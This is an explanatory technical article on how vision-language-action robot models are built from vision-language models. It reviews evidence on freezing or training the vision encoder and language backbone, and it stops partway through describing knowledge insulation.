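# Joint fine-tuning of vision and language in embodied agents, and tracing what each part contributes

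## How a pretrained language model becomes a robot controller

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually build one by further training a vision-language model (VLM) on recordings of robots performing tasks. A VLM is a language model joined to a vision encoder and trained on images and text to output text. Its training data contain far more examples of everyday objects, such as spoons, in more settings than robot recordings do, and developers hope to carry some of that knowledge over to the robot. The term VLA dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google system. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works published since RT-2 or shortly before it. Most of the recent models in the survey have between three and seven billion parameters, and a newer group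 with under one billion runs on consumer graphics cards.

Because one network does everything, it is hard to tell which part of the network or its training is responsible for what the robot can do. This was much easier to tell with older robots.

### Separate parts and their interfaces

A conventional robot divides the work among separate programs. A perception program finds the objects in the camera image and outputs their positions. A planner uses those positions and a goal to work out a sequence of steps, and a controller turns each step into motor commands. The programs exchange data that an engineer can read, such as a table of coordinates or a list of steps. If the robot knocks over a glass, the engineer can check the coordinates and, if they were right, check the plan. She can also type in coordinates to test the planner alone, or install a better perception program without changing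 the rest.

Modularity is the ability to replace, test or understand a part on its own. Being able to do one of these does not always mean being able to do the others. For example, an engineer can replace and test an object-detection network without understanding its weights.

The pipeline's weakness was its interfaces. A planner that receives only a table of coordinates cannot take into account how slippery a plate looks. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early vision-based control relied on handcrafted visual features and geometric models, and did not scale because it needed precise models or carefully engineered state descriptions. From the mid-2010s, researchers trained networks to map images directly to motor commands, but these networks needed either a great deal of data or special instrumentation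 for each task.

*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) falls about halfway between the two designs. It fed camera images into PaLM, a large Google language model, and trained the combination to write plans as text. Separate low-level policies, which are functions from what a robot observes to what it does next, then carried out each step. On one tabletop robot, PaLM-E wrote a new subgoal once a second, and the low-level policy turned it into five movements a second. One model handled both perception and planning, but it still passed each step to the low-level policy as an English sentence. In a typical VLA, the network that processes the sentence also outputs the movement.

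### From camera image to internal state

Suppose a robot arm faces a cluttered table with the instruction "put the spoon in the bin". The language model inside the VLA computes with vectors, so both the sentence and the picture of the table must be converted to vectors of the same length. As in other language models, a tokeniser cuts the sentence into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each.

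The image has to be processed before the language model can use it. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with seven billion parameters. Its vision encoder, which has 600 million parameters, cuts the image into patches and outputs a vector for each one. This encoder is made up of two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, and the model joins their outputs end to end. The developers chose this pair because DINOv2 features help with spatial reasoning. A small two-layer network called a projector then converts each patch vector into the form that the language model, Llama 2, takes as input.

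PaLM-E's developers had written the same idea as a formula. The vector xᵢ at position i of the input is

xᵢ = γ(wᵢ), if position i holds a text token wᵢ

xᵢ = φⱼ(Oⱼ)ᵢ, if position i belongs to an observation Oⱼ

Here γ is the lookup table for words and φⱼ is the encoder for the observation Oⱼ. One image usually fills many positions, so φⱼ outputs a sequence of vectors and the subscript i picks one of them. For camera images, φ is a vision encoder followed by a learned projection. PaLM-E also accepted lists of object poses as observations. Many VLAs add the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, either written out as text or passed through a small separate projection.

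From this point the language model processes picture vectors and word vectors in the same way. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every transformer layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back in. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, which the layer compares with the keys of the positions it can draw on. The better a key matches, the more of that position's content (its value) the layer moves across. For example, the vector at the word "spoon" can take in content from the image patches that show the spoon. The architecture doesn't set a layer where perception must end and planning must begin, or a format for passing results from one to the other.

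Even the vision encoder is optional. NEO-VLA, the model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), instead uses a light convolutional network to turn each region of 32 by 32 pixels into one token. Its 40-layer backbone (the pretrained VLM inside a VLA, as distinct from the parts added for control) does the rest of the visual processing. Researchers therefore can't study what vision contributes to such a robot by swapping out a separate encoder.

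### Actions as tokens

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. RT-2 and OpenVLA keep that output unchanged and assign some of the tokens to robot movements.

An OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the gripper through space, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. If that range were four centimetres per step for sideways movement, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. Llama's tokeniser had only 100 spare slots for new tokens, so OpenVLA followed RT-2 and overwrote the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary, making each represent a bin.

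Training then uses the standard loss for language models, the cross-entropy:

L = −Σⱼ Mⱼ log p(yⱼ₊₁ | x₁, …, xⱼ)

The term p(yⱼ₊₁ | x₁, …, xⱼ) is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given everything up to position j. The mask Mⱼ is 1 where the next token counts towards the loss and 0 elsewhere; OpenVLA counts only action tokens. If the model gives the correct bin a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The developers trained OpenVLA for 27 passes through the data, whereas language models usually get one or two. They did this because success on the real robot kept rising until the model predicted more than 95% of the training tokens correctly.

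This route needs no new parts in the VLM, but it sacrifices precision and speed. Cross-entropy treats the bins as unordered categories, so the loss is the same whether the model puts all the probability on the neighbouring bin or on one at the far end of the range. The model also outputs tokens one at a time, which is slow for the many controllers that now predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. A chunk of 16 seven-number actions would take 112 tokens. A tokeniser called FAST shortens the sequence by compressing the chunk over time, much as image formats compress pictures. Even so, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues) reports that a FAST-based model needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

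### Actions from a separate expert

The other main route adds an action expert, a smaller network that draws on the backbone's internal states and produces continuous movements. Its initial weights are usually random. The company Physical Intelligence introduced the best-known version in 2024 with π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Kadam and Parsa report that π0 produces a chunk in 73 milliseconds on the same type of graphics card.

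In π0, the expert runs alongside the backbone, layer by layer. It has its own weights for computing queries, keys and values, but these vectors have the same dimensions as the backbone's, so the expert's positions can attend to the backbone's. The backbone's positions cannot attend to the expert's, so information flows only from the backbone to the expert when the robot acts. During training, the error signal can still travel back from the expert into the backbone.

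Most such experts learn by flow matching, a method in which a network learns to turn random noise step by step into an action chunk. Call the demonstrated chunk a, and let ω be random noise of the same size. Training draws a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

z = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The expert f receives the mixture z along with τ and the backbone's states c, and has to predict the difference between noise and action. In slightly simplified notation the loss is

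L = E ‖(ω − a) − f(z, τ, c)‖²

where E is the average over demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ. To act, the robot's software starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and moves in small steps towards τ = 1. The predicted difference points from the action to the noise, so each step of size δ subtracts it: the new z is z − δ·f(z, τ, c). A handful of steps is enough.

Starting from noise helps when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose that half of the demonstrations pass a mug on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs a single chunk and minimises the squared error will learn the average of the two, a path that hits the mug. With flow matching, the first step also points towards the average, but as z moves to one side, the predictions shift towards that side, and the finished chunk passes the mug on the left or on the right. Predicting actions as tokens also works,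 because the model can give two bins half the probability each. Still, simple regression sometimes does very well. OpenVLA-OFT, a later recipe for fine-tuning OpenVLA, trains the model to predict whole chunks of continuous actions with an absolute-error loss, and it raised the model's average success on one simulated benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1%.

Developers attach the expert in different ways. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, the VLM runs 10 times a second and passes its features to an action module, trained jointly with it, that outputs movements 120 times a second. Kadam and Parsa call this a dual system. They class π0 as a single network, because its expert draws on the backbone at every layer. In *VLAFlow* (2026), the expert reuses stored states from many layers of a four-billion-parameter VLM and never processes the images itself. π0.5, the successor to π0, outputs a short text subtask such as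 "pick up the pillow" before it outputs movements. A hierarchical system passes such text, or a drawn path, to a separately trained policy.

### Training the parts together

Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The software computes the gradient layer by layer, from the output backwards. A training step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

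In end-to-end training, that backward pass runs through the whole model, so an error in the gripper's position changes the action output, the transformer layers, the projector and the vision encoder in the same step. The parts adapt to one another, which improves performance but makes the system less modular, because the vision encoder learns to produce whatever vectors suit this particular backbone, and no engineer has specified what they should contain.

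Freezing a component means keeping its weights fixed while the rest of the system trains. Gradients can still pass through it to earlier parts. PaLM-E tried freezing the language model, so that the encoder had to learn to produce vectors that an unchanged language model could use. The frozen version was better than the version trained in full at recognising whether a robot's action had succeeded, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.91 against 0.77, but worse at judging whether an action was possible, with 0.87 against 0.91. PaLM-E only had to output text, which a language model does already. When the output is movement, freezing tends to fail, and OpenVLA found it crucial to train the vision encoder too. NVIDIA kept the VLM of GR00T N1.5 frozen, then unfroze its top four layers in the next version.

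A stop-gradient blocks the backward signal at one point, but the weights behind it can still learn from a different loss. In the knowledge-insulation paper, Driess and colleagues place one between the action expert and the VLM backbone because robot training can erase some of what the backbone learned in pretraining. They train the backbone on action tokens instead.

Researchers use linear probes to study a trained model; the robot does not need them. They run the model on many scenes, save the vector at some layer, and train a classifier that only takes weighted sums of the vector's entries to predict, for example, whether the gripper is holding something. If the classifier does well on new scenes, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form. A probe cannot show whether the policy uses that information.

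### Current systems and common benchmarks

As of late 2026, the newest VLA from a large laboratory is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it on 10 November as the company's most capable. It follows a family that Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, with one VLA for full humanoids, a smaller one that runs on the robot itself, and a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, describes the reasoning model as planning a task and then handing the motor work to any given VLA, which keeps planning separate from motor control, as in older systems. Other current VLAs are Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April, Alibaba's Qwen-VLA, from May, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Google's general Gemini 4 models can also control robot arms, but they do so by writing and running code, so they are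 not VLAs.

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, so they still use OpenVLA and the early GR00T models, whose weights are public, despite their age.

Many published success rates come from three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO groups tasks for a Franka arm into suites that test spatial layout, objects, goals and long sequences. CALVIN tests long chains of instructed tasks in four environments, and models are often trained in three and tested in the fourth. SimplerEnv simulates two real robot set-ups, and its scores correlate strongly with results on the real robots.

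LIBERO is the most widely reported of these benchmarks and also the most saturated. Kadam and Parsa list four models with scores between 97% and 98.6%. One of them, SimVLA, had no robot pretraining before it was trained on LIBERO's own demonstrations, so a high score on LIBERO is weak evidence of what large-scale robot data adds.

### What "component" can mean

When researchers credit a robot's ability to a component, that component may be a module, a training ingredient or an internal representation. A module is a piece of the architecture, such as the vision encoder or the action expert. A training ingredient is a dataset, a pretraining stage or a loss. An internal representation might be a direction in the residual stream that tracks a spoon's position.

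An experiment in the PaLM-E paper shows how easily the first two can be confused. The system had to plan how to grasp and stack objects, with a frozen language model and only 320 training examples for each of two kinds of planning problem. With a standard vision encoder and data from that one robot, it solved 30.6% and 32.9% of the problems. Adding data from other robots and the web, with the architecture unchanged, raised success to 74.1% and 74.6%, so this gain came from a training ingredient. A different encoder, which represents a scene as a set of separate objects in three dimensions, reached 82.5% and 76.2% without the large mixture of data.

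The second gain may come partly from the object-based encoder's earlier training rather than from the module itself, because the encoder had already learned to predict how a scene looks from a new viewpoint, using images from the same environment. OpenVLA's comparison of backbones has the same problem. One VLM, LLaVA, beat another, IDEFICS-1, by 35 percentage points on tasks where the robot had to pick the object named in the instruction. The two models differ in both their components and their training data, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

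Neither experiment included an examination of the network's internals, so the PaLM-E result does not show whether the extra data improved the model's internal record of where the objects were or its use of a record it already had. A linear probe could help test the first possibility, but it would not show which dataset the information came from.

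## Why the vision encoder is usually trained rather than frozen

Most VLA developers train the vision encoder along with everything else, because robots with frozen encoders have usually done much worse. The encoder still looks like the safest part of a VLA to freeze, because training it on a narrow range of tabletop scenes might spoil what it learned in pretraining. VLM developers often freeze it, and *OpenVLA* cites earlier work in which this produced better VLMs.

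### What a caption leaves out

Many VLMs use encoders such as SigLIP or CLIP, which are trained to match images to their captions. "A spoon on a table" is a correct caption whichever way the handle points, and it stays correct if the spoon moves two centimetres, so this training does little to make the encoder record exactly where the spoon is. Question answering requires more spatial detail, such as whether the spoon is to the left of the bowl, but seldom its position to the centimetre. Grasping the spoon does require that precision, because a gripper that closes two centimetres to one side of the handle misses it.

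Cutting the image into patches adds to the difficulty. With an image 224 pixels wide and patches of 14 pixels, the encoder outputs a 16 by 16 grid of vectors. If the image spans 80 centimetres of table, each patch covers 5 centimetres. A vector's place in the grid locates the spoon only to the nearest patch, so any finer detail has to be in the vector's entries. OpenVLA suggests that pretrained encoders may not keep enough of this detail for precise control.

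### What freezing costs

The developers tested this early in the project, in 2024, by training two different VLMs on recordings of a small WidowX arm, each with a trained and a frozen encoder. In the trials they ran both ways, the robot succeeded in 48 of 60 with a trained encoder (80.0%) and 28 of 60 with a frozen one (46.7%). Freezing hurt one VLM much more than the other, cutting its successes from 18 to 5 out of 20, compared with a drop from 30 to 23 out of 40. The developers also abandoned some frozen runs because the arm moved erratically and almost never succeeded. The success rates above exclude those runs, so they may understate the harm from freezing.

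A second test in *OpenVLA* adapted the finished model, whose encoder had already been trained on a large robot dataset, to a Franka arm. Freezing the encoder during this adaptation lowered the average score from 69.7% to 47.0%. The entire drop came from trials with conditions like those in the demonstrations, where the score fell from 18.5 to 10 out of 22. In the 11 trials with different conditions, the frozen version scored 5.5 and the fully trained one 4.5. Eleven trials are too few to establish much, but the effect of freezing may depend on how closely the test matches the demonstrations.

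Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, ran a larger and more uniform comparison. They turned each VLM into a VLA in the same way, by adding one learnable token and a small network that converts the token's final vector into an action chunk. These additions make up less than 1% of the parameters. The model's input includes a single camera image but no information about the arm's position. On CALVIN, they tested the models on 1,000 sequences of five tasks in the environment held out of training. For SimplerEnv, they trained the models on BridgeData V2, a set of real WidowX recordings, and tested them on four simulated tasks, 24 times each.

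| Model | Trainable weights | CALVIN tasks completed per sequence (of 5) | SimplerEnv success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, all trained | 3.8B | 3.856 | 48.00% |
| Vision encoder frozen | 3.1B | 2.855 | 23.95% |
| Word embeddings frozen | 3.4B | 3.849 | 46.88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all trained | 8.3B | 4.057 | 46.75% |
| Vision encoder frozen | 7.6B | 2.823 | 25.50% |
| Word embeddings frozen | 7.8B | 3.874 | 48.96% |
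| PaliGemma-1, all trained | 2.9B | 3.506 | 55.25% |
| Vision encoder frozen | 2.5B | 0.495 | 13.25% |
| Word embeddings frozen | 2.7B | 3.485 | 52.25% |

Freezing the vision encoder lowered the two Qwen models' CALVIN scores by more than a quarter and their SimplerEnv success by about half. PaliGemma almost stopped working. Freezing the word embeddings (the lookup table for tokens) changed little. SimplerEnv had 96 trials per model, so a difference of three points is about three trials. The language model's layers were still training when the word embeddings were frozen, so this control does not show that a robot could do without adapting those layers.

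### Simpler explanations

Freezing the encoder leaves fewer weights to train, but the 7B model's results show that this is not the main reason performance drops. With its encoder frozen, the 7B model still has 7.6 billion trainable weights, twice as many as the fully trained 3B model, yet it completes 2.823 tasks per sequence compared with 3.856 for the 3B model. It even does slightly worse than the 3B model when both encoders are frozen, despite having 4.5 billion more trainable weights. This makes sense if the encoder discards detail that the robot needs, because later layers cannot recover it.

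Low image resolution does not appear to explain the frozen encoder's weaker results. When Zhang and colleagues raised the resolution from 224 to 768 pixels, the score of the 3B model with a frozen encoder fell from 2.855 to 2.715, and the fully trained model's score barely changed. OpenVLA had also reported no benefit from raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels.

Unrealistic simulator images do not fully explain why the encoder needs training. They may be part of the reason on CALVIN, where both training and testing use rendered scenes. On SimplerEnv, however, the training images are real photographs, so training on them could not have taught the encoder to cope with renderings, and freezing the encoder still lowered performance by 21 to 42 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also found that first tuning the encoder on robot actions from those photographs and then freezing it recovers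 much of the loss. OpenVLA's tests all used a real arm.

Pretraining can still help. Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed 1.381 tasks when it started from random weights, less than half its score with a pretrained, frozen encoder. PaliGemma was the exception, completing 1.129 tasks from random weights, more than twice as many as with its pretrained encoder frozen. The paper does not explain why freezing the encoder lowers PaliGemma's score so much more than the Qwen models' scores.

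Captions can't be the whole explanation either. DINOv2, which OpenVLA uses for its spatial features, learned from images alone. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a policy around DINOv2 with 48.9 million parameters and no VLM. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of LIBERO trials when the encoder was trained with the rest of the policy, and in 77.2% when the encoder was frozen. With an encoder of the same design trained from random weights, it succeeded in 78.1%. Pretraining therefore added almost 19 points, but only when the encoder could then adapt. Each figure comes from a single training run.

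DINOv3, the next encoder in the series, gave a similar result in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, a 2026 paper on small robot policies. Training the encoder raised success from 32.6% to 55.6%. All the trained encoders, including two from VLMs, scored between 51.8% and 55.6%, so the choice of encoder mattered much less than whether it was trained to predict movement.

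### Measuring how well vision fits movement

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this mismatch without running a robot. The score, S², is high when scenes that the model represents similarly are also scenes in which the robot should move similarly.

To compute it, they take 6,000 recorded episodes from DROID, a dataset of Franka arms working in homes, kitchens and offices. They draw one random camera frame from each episode and run it through the model with the written instruction. The episode's sensory vector z is the average of the model's output vectors over all image and text positions. They also record what the arm did next as a list of h steps, each with seven numbers that give the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

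They then compare every pair of episodes i and j in two ways. The sensory distance is 1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The motor distance comes from dynamic time warping, a method that stretches one movement against the other in time, so that a slow reach and a fast reach along the same path count as similar. Each episode thus has a list S(i) of its k nearest neighbours by sensory distance and a list M(i) of its k nearest by motor distance, with k = 10. The basic score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

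overlap = (1/Nk) Σᵢ |S(i) ∩ M(i)|

Suppose a frame shows a spoon at the left edge of the table. Its motor neighbours are episodes in which the arm also reached to the left. These overlap heavily with its neighbours in the model's vectors if the vectors group the frame with others that have some target on the left, but very little if they group it with other spoons, wherever they lie. S² is a centred and normalised count of the shared neighbours, with more weight given to those whose sensory vectors are more similar.

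Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by Zhang and colleagues' recipe, once with the encoder frozen and once without. At h = 7, S² was 0.0245 for the fully trained model and 0.0144 for the one with the frozen encoder, which is 41% lower. The frozen-encoder model's success on SimplerEnv was also 40% lower. They conclude that freezing prevents the gain in alignment from full training. Their figures suggest that training with a frozen encoder also reduces alignment. The original VLM scored 0.0188 before any robot training, so full training raised alignment by about 30%, while training everything except the encoder lowered it by about 23%. Since a frozen encoder's output stays the same, that fall must have happened in the language layers.

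This is still a correlation, because freezing the encoder affects everything after it and could reduce alignment and success separately. The result also comes from one pair of models. Xie and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best success rate for each, step 10,000 for the fully trained model and step 30,000 for the frozen one, so the two also differ in how long they trained.

Evidence from other models adds only a little support. Across 12 VLAs, S² and SimplerEnv success had a correlation of 0.717, but π0 had the lowest S² and still beat four of the others. For five policies on real robots, the correlation was 0.429 with movements of seven steps, the length Xie and colleagues had fixed in advance, and was not statistically significant. It was 0.831 with movements of 110 steps, a length they call exploratory. To show that alignment causes success, someone would have to raise S² directly,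 for example with an extra loss term, and check whether the robot improves. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done this.

### A robot that does better with a frozen encoder

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OTTER*, report the opposite result. OTTER is a VLA that keeps CLIP frozen and uses it to find the parts of the image that match the words of the instruction. Let W hold the vectors for the words and V the vectors for the image patches, all scaled to length one. OTTER computes

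F = softmax(WVᵀ / T)(V + P)

The product WVᵀ gives the similarity between each word and each patch. The softmax turns a word's similarities into weights that sum to one, and the temperature T, the only trained part of this step, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the best match. P contains a code for each patch's location. For the word "radish", the result is mostly the content of the patches that show the radish and their locations. A small transformer receives a summary of F, along with the instruction and the arm's pose, and predicts the next 12 movements.

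Huang and colleagues trained several versions on 724 pick-and-place demonstrations with a real Franka arm. They ran 100 trials on the training tasks and 70 on tasks with new objects or new combinations of objects.

| Version of OTTER | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP frozen | 68% | 62% |
| CLIP trained with the rest | 26% | 15% |
| CLIP frozen, no matching of patches to words | 29% | 4% |
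| CLIP frozen, no arm pose | 40% | 29% |
| Small vision encoder trained from scratch | 17% | 11% |

Training CLIP lowered performance by 42 points on familiar tasks and 47 on unseen ones. The authors attribute this to damage to CLIP's vision-language understanding. In their example images, the trained CLIP responds to the background instead of the object named in the instruction, while the frozen CLIP still highlights that object.

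### Why the results disagree

The third row of the table largely resolves the conflict. When Huang and colleagues passed image and text features to the policy separately, as most VLAs do, the frozen encoder worked badly for them too. OTTER succeeds because it uses CLIP for something CLIP does well, matching words to regions, and gets the location from P. Since F averages the location codes of several patches, it may locate an object more precisely than a single patch could. Condensing the image also seems to help by itself. In Chen and colleagues' policy, whose encoder is trained, reducing each camera view from 256 vectors to 48 raised success on LIBERO from 83.2% to 97.0%.

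Another difference is that OTTER receives the pose of its arm, whereas VLM4VLA's encoder has to supply the positions of both the gripper and the spoon. Without the pose, OTTER with frozen CLIP dropped by 28 points on training tasks and 33 on unseen ones. Withholding the pose may therefore explain some of VLM4VLA's loss from freezing, but probably not all of it, because Chen and colleagues' policy also receives the arm's state and still dropped by about 20 points when its encoder was frozen.

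OTTER's comparison may also have been unfair to the trained encoder. The trained version had only 724 demonstrations, while BridgeData V2 has tens of thousands. The paper lists a single learning rate, 0.0003, which is 15 times the rate that worked best for OpenVLA in a search over several orders of magnitude. OTTER's matching step also needs the image and word vectors to stay comparable, and an action loss doesn't directly keep them so. In a VLM, by contrast, the language layers can adjust as the encoder changes. Ordinary overfitting would mostly hurt unseen tasks, but the trained version also failed on tasks it was trained on, which suggests that the training went wrong. The result is good evidence against tuning CLIP this way on a small dataset, but much weaker evidence against training vision encoders in general.

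Finally, the tests measure different abilities. OTTER's unseen tasks require the robot to recognise objects that were not in its demonstrations, which is where CLIP's original knowledge is most useful. In simulation, OTTER scored 85% on familiar LIBERO tasks and a fine-tuned OpenVLA scored 84%, but on unseen tasks OTTER led by 59% to 29%. CALVIN's fourth environment mainly changes the scene's colours and layout, and SimplerEnv's tasks involve a carrot, an eggplant, a spoon and a cube. Success on these two benchmarks depends more on precise movement than on recognising a wide range of objects.

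Two experiments would narrow the disagreement further. One would train CLIP within OTTER at a lower learning rate on a large dataset, and the other would give VLM4VLA the arm's pose as an input and test it on unfamiliar objects. Huang and colleagues pretrained the frozen version of OTTER on a large collection of robot data, after which it reached 72% on training tasks and 73% on unseen ones, but they report no equivalent result with CLIP trained.

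### What the encoder can lose in training

Training the encoder can erase visual information even when it makes a robot more successful. The action loss depends only on the movement, so if the demonstrations call for the same reach towards a red mug and a blue one, the encoder can give both mugs the same vector without increasing the loss. *FiberTune* (2026) describes this as discarding visual differences that are meaningful but do not change the action. The problem appears only when both mugs are on the table and someone asks for the blue one.

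In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in OpenVLA. They gave models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether the object was there, and plotted the internal vector at the object's name. In Prismatic, the VLM from which OpenVLA was trained, the three kinds of object formed separate clusters. In OpenVLA the clusters overlapped. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and OpenVLA's robot training contained no questions of this kind. The vectors also come from the language layers, so they don't show whether the encoder caused the overlap.

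*MAPS* (2025) describes more direct evidence about the encoder from an earlier project, ReVLA. After robot training, depth maps derived from the DINOv2 encoder's features had become blurred and nearly uniform. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) reports that action training also makes depth harder to decode from a VLM's late layers. These findings seem odd if encoders need training to supply spatial detail. Perhaps the action loss preserves only the geometric detail that predicts the demonstrated movements.

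How much visual grounding a model loses seems to depend on how it was trained. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) measures how strongly an object's name attends to the image patches showing that object after it has been moved. In PaliGemma, this attention is well above the image average. It is close to that average in π0 but 6.4 times the average in π0.5, and this difference existed before either model was trained on LIBERO. Yet π0.5's arm still mostly went to where the object had been during training, so attention to the right patches does not guarantee that a model will act correctly.

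Some developers now try to get the benefits of both freezing and training. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) duplicates the encoder, freezes one copy, trains the other and joins their outputs. If a model already has two encoders, as OpenVLA does, the method freezes one of them. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) goes further and freezes the whole encoder and the lower half of the language layers in its model, VLAct, during continued pretraining on robot data. Only the upper language layers and the action heads learn at that stage.

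## How the action loss changes the language backbone

The language layers contain most of a typical VLA's weights, and they connect words in an instruction, such as "spoon", with the right part of the image. Like the vision encoder, they have to adapt to robot control. In many current models, part of the error signal that adapts them comes from an action expert whose weights start out random.

### One training step

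In the first training step of a model built like π0, the training software picks a demonstration, which consists of camera images, an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin" and the 50 actions that the arm performed next. Each of the backbone's 18 layers computes keys and values for the images and the words. From these and the noisy chunk z, the expert has to predict ω − a, the noise minus the demonstrated chunk.

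With random weights, the expert predicts badly, so the error e = f(z, τ, c) − (ω − a) is large. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2e. The backward pass carries this gradient through the expert and splits it in every attention layer. Part of it adjusts the expert's own weights. The rest goes to the backbone's keys and values, where it measures how the loss would change if the expert attended to other positions or received different content from them. It then continues through the earlier language layers to the projector and the vision encoder.

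As the error propagates back to the backbone, it is multiplied by the expert's weights, so those weights determine which of the backbone's features change. Suppose the backbone's state is h = (1, 1) and the expert outputs w·h, with random weights w = (0.1, −0.8). If the target is 0.5, the output is −0.7 and the error is −1.2. The gradient of the squared error with respect to h is 2 × (−1.2) × w = (−0.24, 1.92), so the second entry changes eight times as much as the first, only because it was randomly given a larger weight. If that entry separated spoons from forks, the update would disturb a useful distinction to fit expert weights that will soon change.

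Predicting action tokens carries less of this risk. The output layer that turns the backbone's final vectors into token probabilities is already pretrained, so the error doesn't pass through a large, randomly initialized network before reaching the backbone.

### The spoon and the trash

Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) shows an error that such updates may have caused. A robot running π0 is clearing a table, with one container for dishes and cutlery and another for trash. When an operator tells it to put the spoon in the dish bin, it picks up a piece of trash instead.

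The model may make this mistake because the trash has to leave the table eventually. In recordings of people clearing tables, almost any object within reach is a sensible next target, so a model can predict the movements fairly well from the image alone. Physical Intelligence hypothesizes that the expert's gradients disturb the backbone's handling of language, and that the model therefore learns other correlations first.

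A single video only illustrates the problem, but Driess and colleagues measured it in the knowledge-insulation paper. They recorded how often robots went for the object that the operator named, and π0 did worse than models whose backbones were shielded from the expert's gradients. One comparison supports the idea that the new weights cause the problem. In it, they trained a version in which the backbone itself denoises the actions, so that only small input and output projections start from random weights, and this version followed instructions better than π0. They also tried two formats for giving the model the robot's joint positions, and ruled out the format as the cause because π0 did worse with both. None of these experiments measures the gradients themselves, and the paper describes interference as the presumed cause.

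### Freezing the whole backbone

Freezing the backbone would prevent any damage, but Driess and colleagues report 0% performance when they trained only the expert. They tested this on shirt folding and on a task in which an arm had to open a kitchen drawer, put objects in it and close it. They attribute the failure to the VLM's pretraining, which included no robot data and so left its representations inadequate for the expert.

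*MAPS* reports similar failures in models without a flow-matching expert. The success rate of one of them, VLA-Adapter, on LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 tasks, fell from 83% with everything trainable to 19% with the whole VLM frozen. Freezing only the language layers lowered it to 29%, so those layers account for most of the loss. MiniVLA-OFT fell from 13.5% to 0% on SimplerEnv, although its starting score was too low for the drop to mean much.

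A frozen VLM can still support robot control. SmolVLA, a small open model that Hugging Face released in 2025, trains only a flow-matching expert on top of a frozen VLM, and it works in simulation and on inexpensive real arms. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 also kept its VLM frozen. These examples don't show how much freezing reduces performance, since measuring that would require training the same model with and without freezing on the same data.

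The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A robot can pick up a cube from a familiar table with little more than the cube's rough position and a well-trained expert, but to fold a shirt it needs to know the shape of the cloth throughout. The VLMs also differ, and one pretrained on more pointing and localisation may already supply much of what an expert needs. The 0% result therefore applies to PaliGemma, the VLM that Driess and colleagues used, with a 300-million-parameter expert on two hard tasks.

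### Knowledge insulation

In knowledge insulation, the model learns each demonstrated chunk in two forms. The backbone predicts it as FAST tokens, and the expert predicts it as continuous movement. The training data also include examples without any movement, such as captions, questions about images and the locations of household objects. Some robot recordings come with a text label for what the robot should do next. In slightly simplified notation, the combined loss is

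L = E[ −Σⱼ Mⱼ log p(yⱼ₊₁ | x₁, …, xⱼ) + α Mᵃ ‖(ω − a) − f(z, τ, c)‖² ]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss over text and action tokens, and the second is the flow-matching loss. The mask Mᵃ is 1 for examples that contain a demonstrated movement and 0 otherwise, and α sets the weight of the second term.

The action tokens serve as a substitute training signal. To predict the token for a reach to the left, the backbone has to represent where the spoon is relative to the gripper. The expert needs the same information and can read it from the backbone's states, even though the expert's own loss did not train the backbone to represent it.

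An attention mask prevents the FAST tokens and the action expert's positions from attending to each other. The FAST tokens encode the same action chunk that the expert has to predict, so an expert that could attend to them might learn to decode them and ignore the image. These tokens are not available when the robot acts. Driess and colleagues therefore let the expert's positions attend only to the images, the instruction, the robot's state and one another. The FAST tokens attend to the same inputs and to earlier FAST tokens. HybridVLA, an earlier design that lets action tokens attend to the continuous actions, did much worse on the drawer task. It also uses simple bins instead of FAST, so the mask may not explain the whole gap.

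The last element is the stop-gradient. Write sg(v) for an operation that returns v unchanged in the forward pass but has a gradient of zero. Let Qₐ, Kₐ and Vₐ be the expert's queries, keys and values, and K_b and V_b the backbone's keys and values. Leaving out the mask, each attention layer of the expert computes

[P_b, Pₐ] = softmax([Qₐ·sg(K_b)ᵀ, Qₐ·Kₐᵀ])

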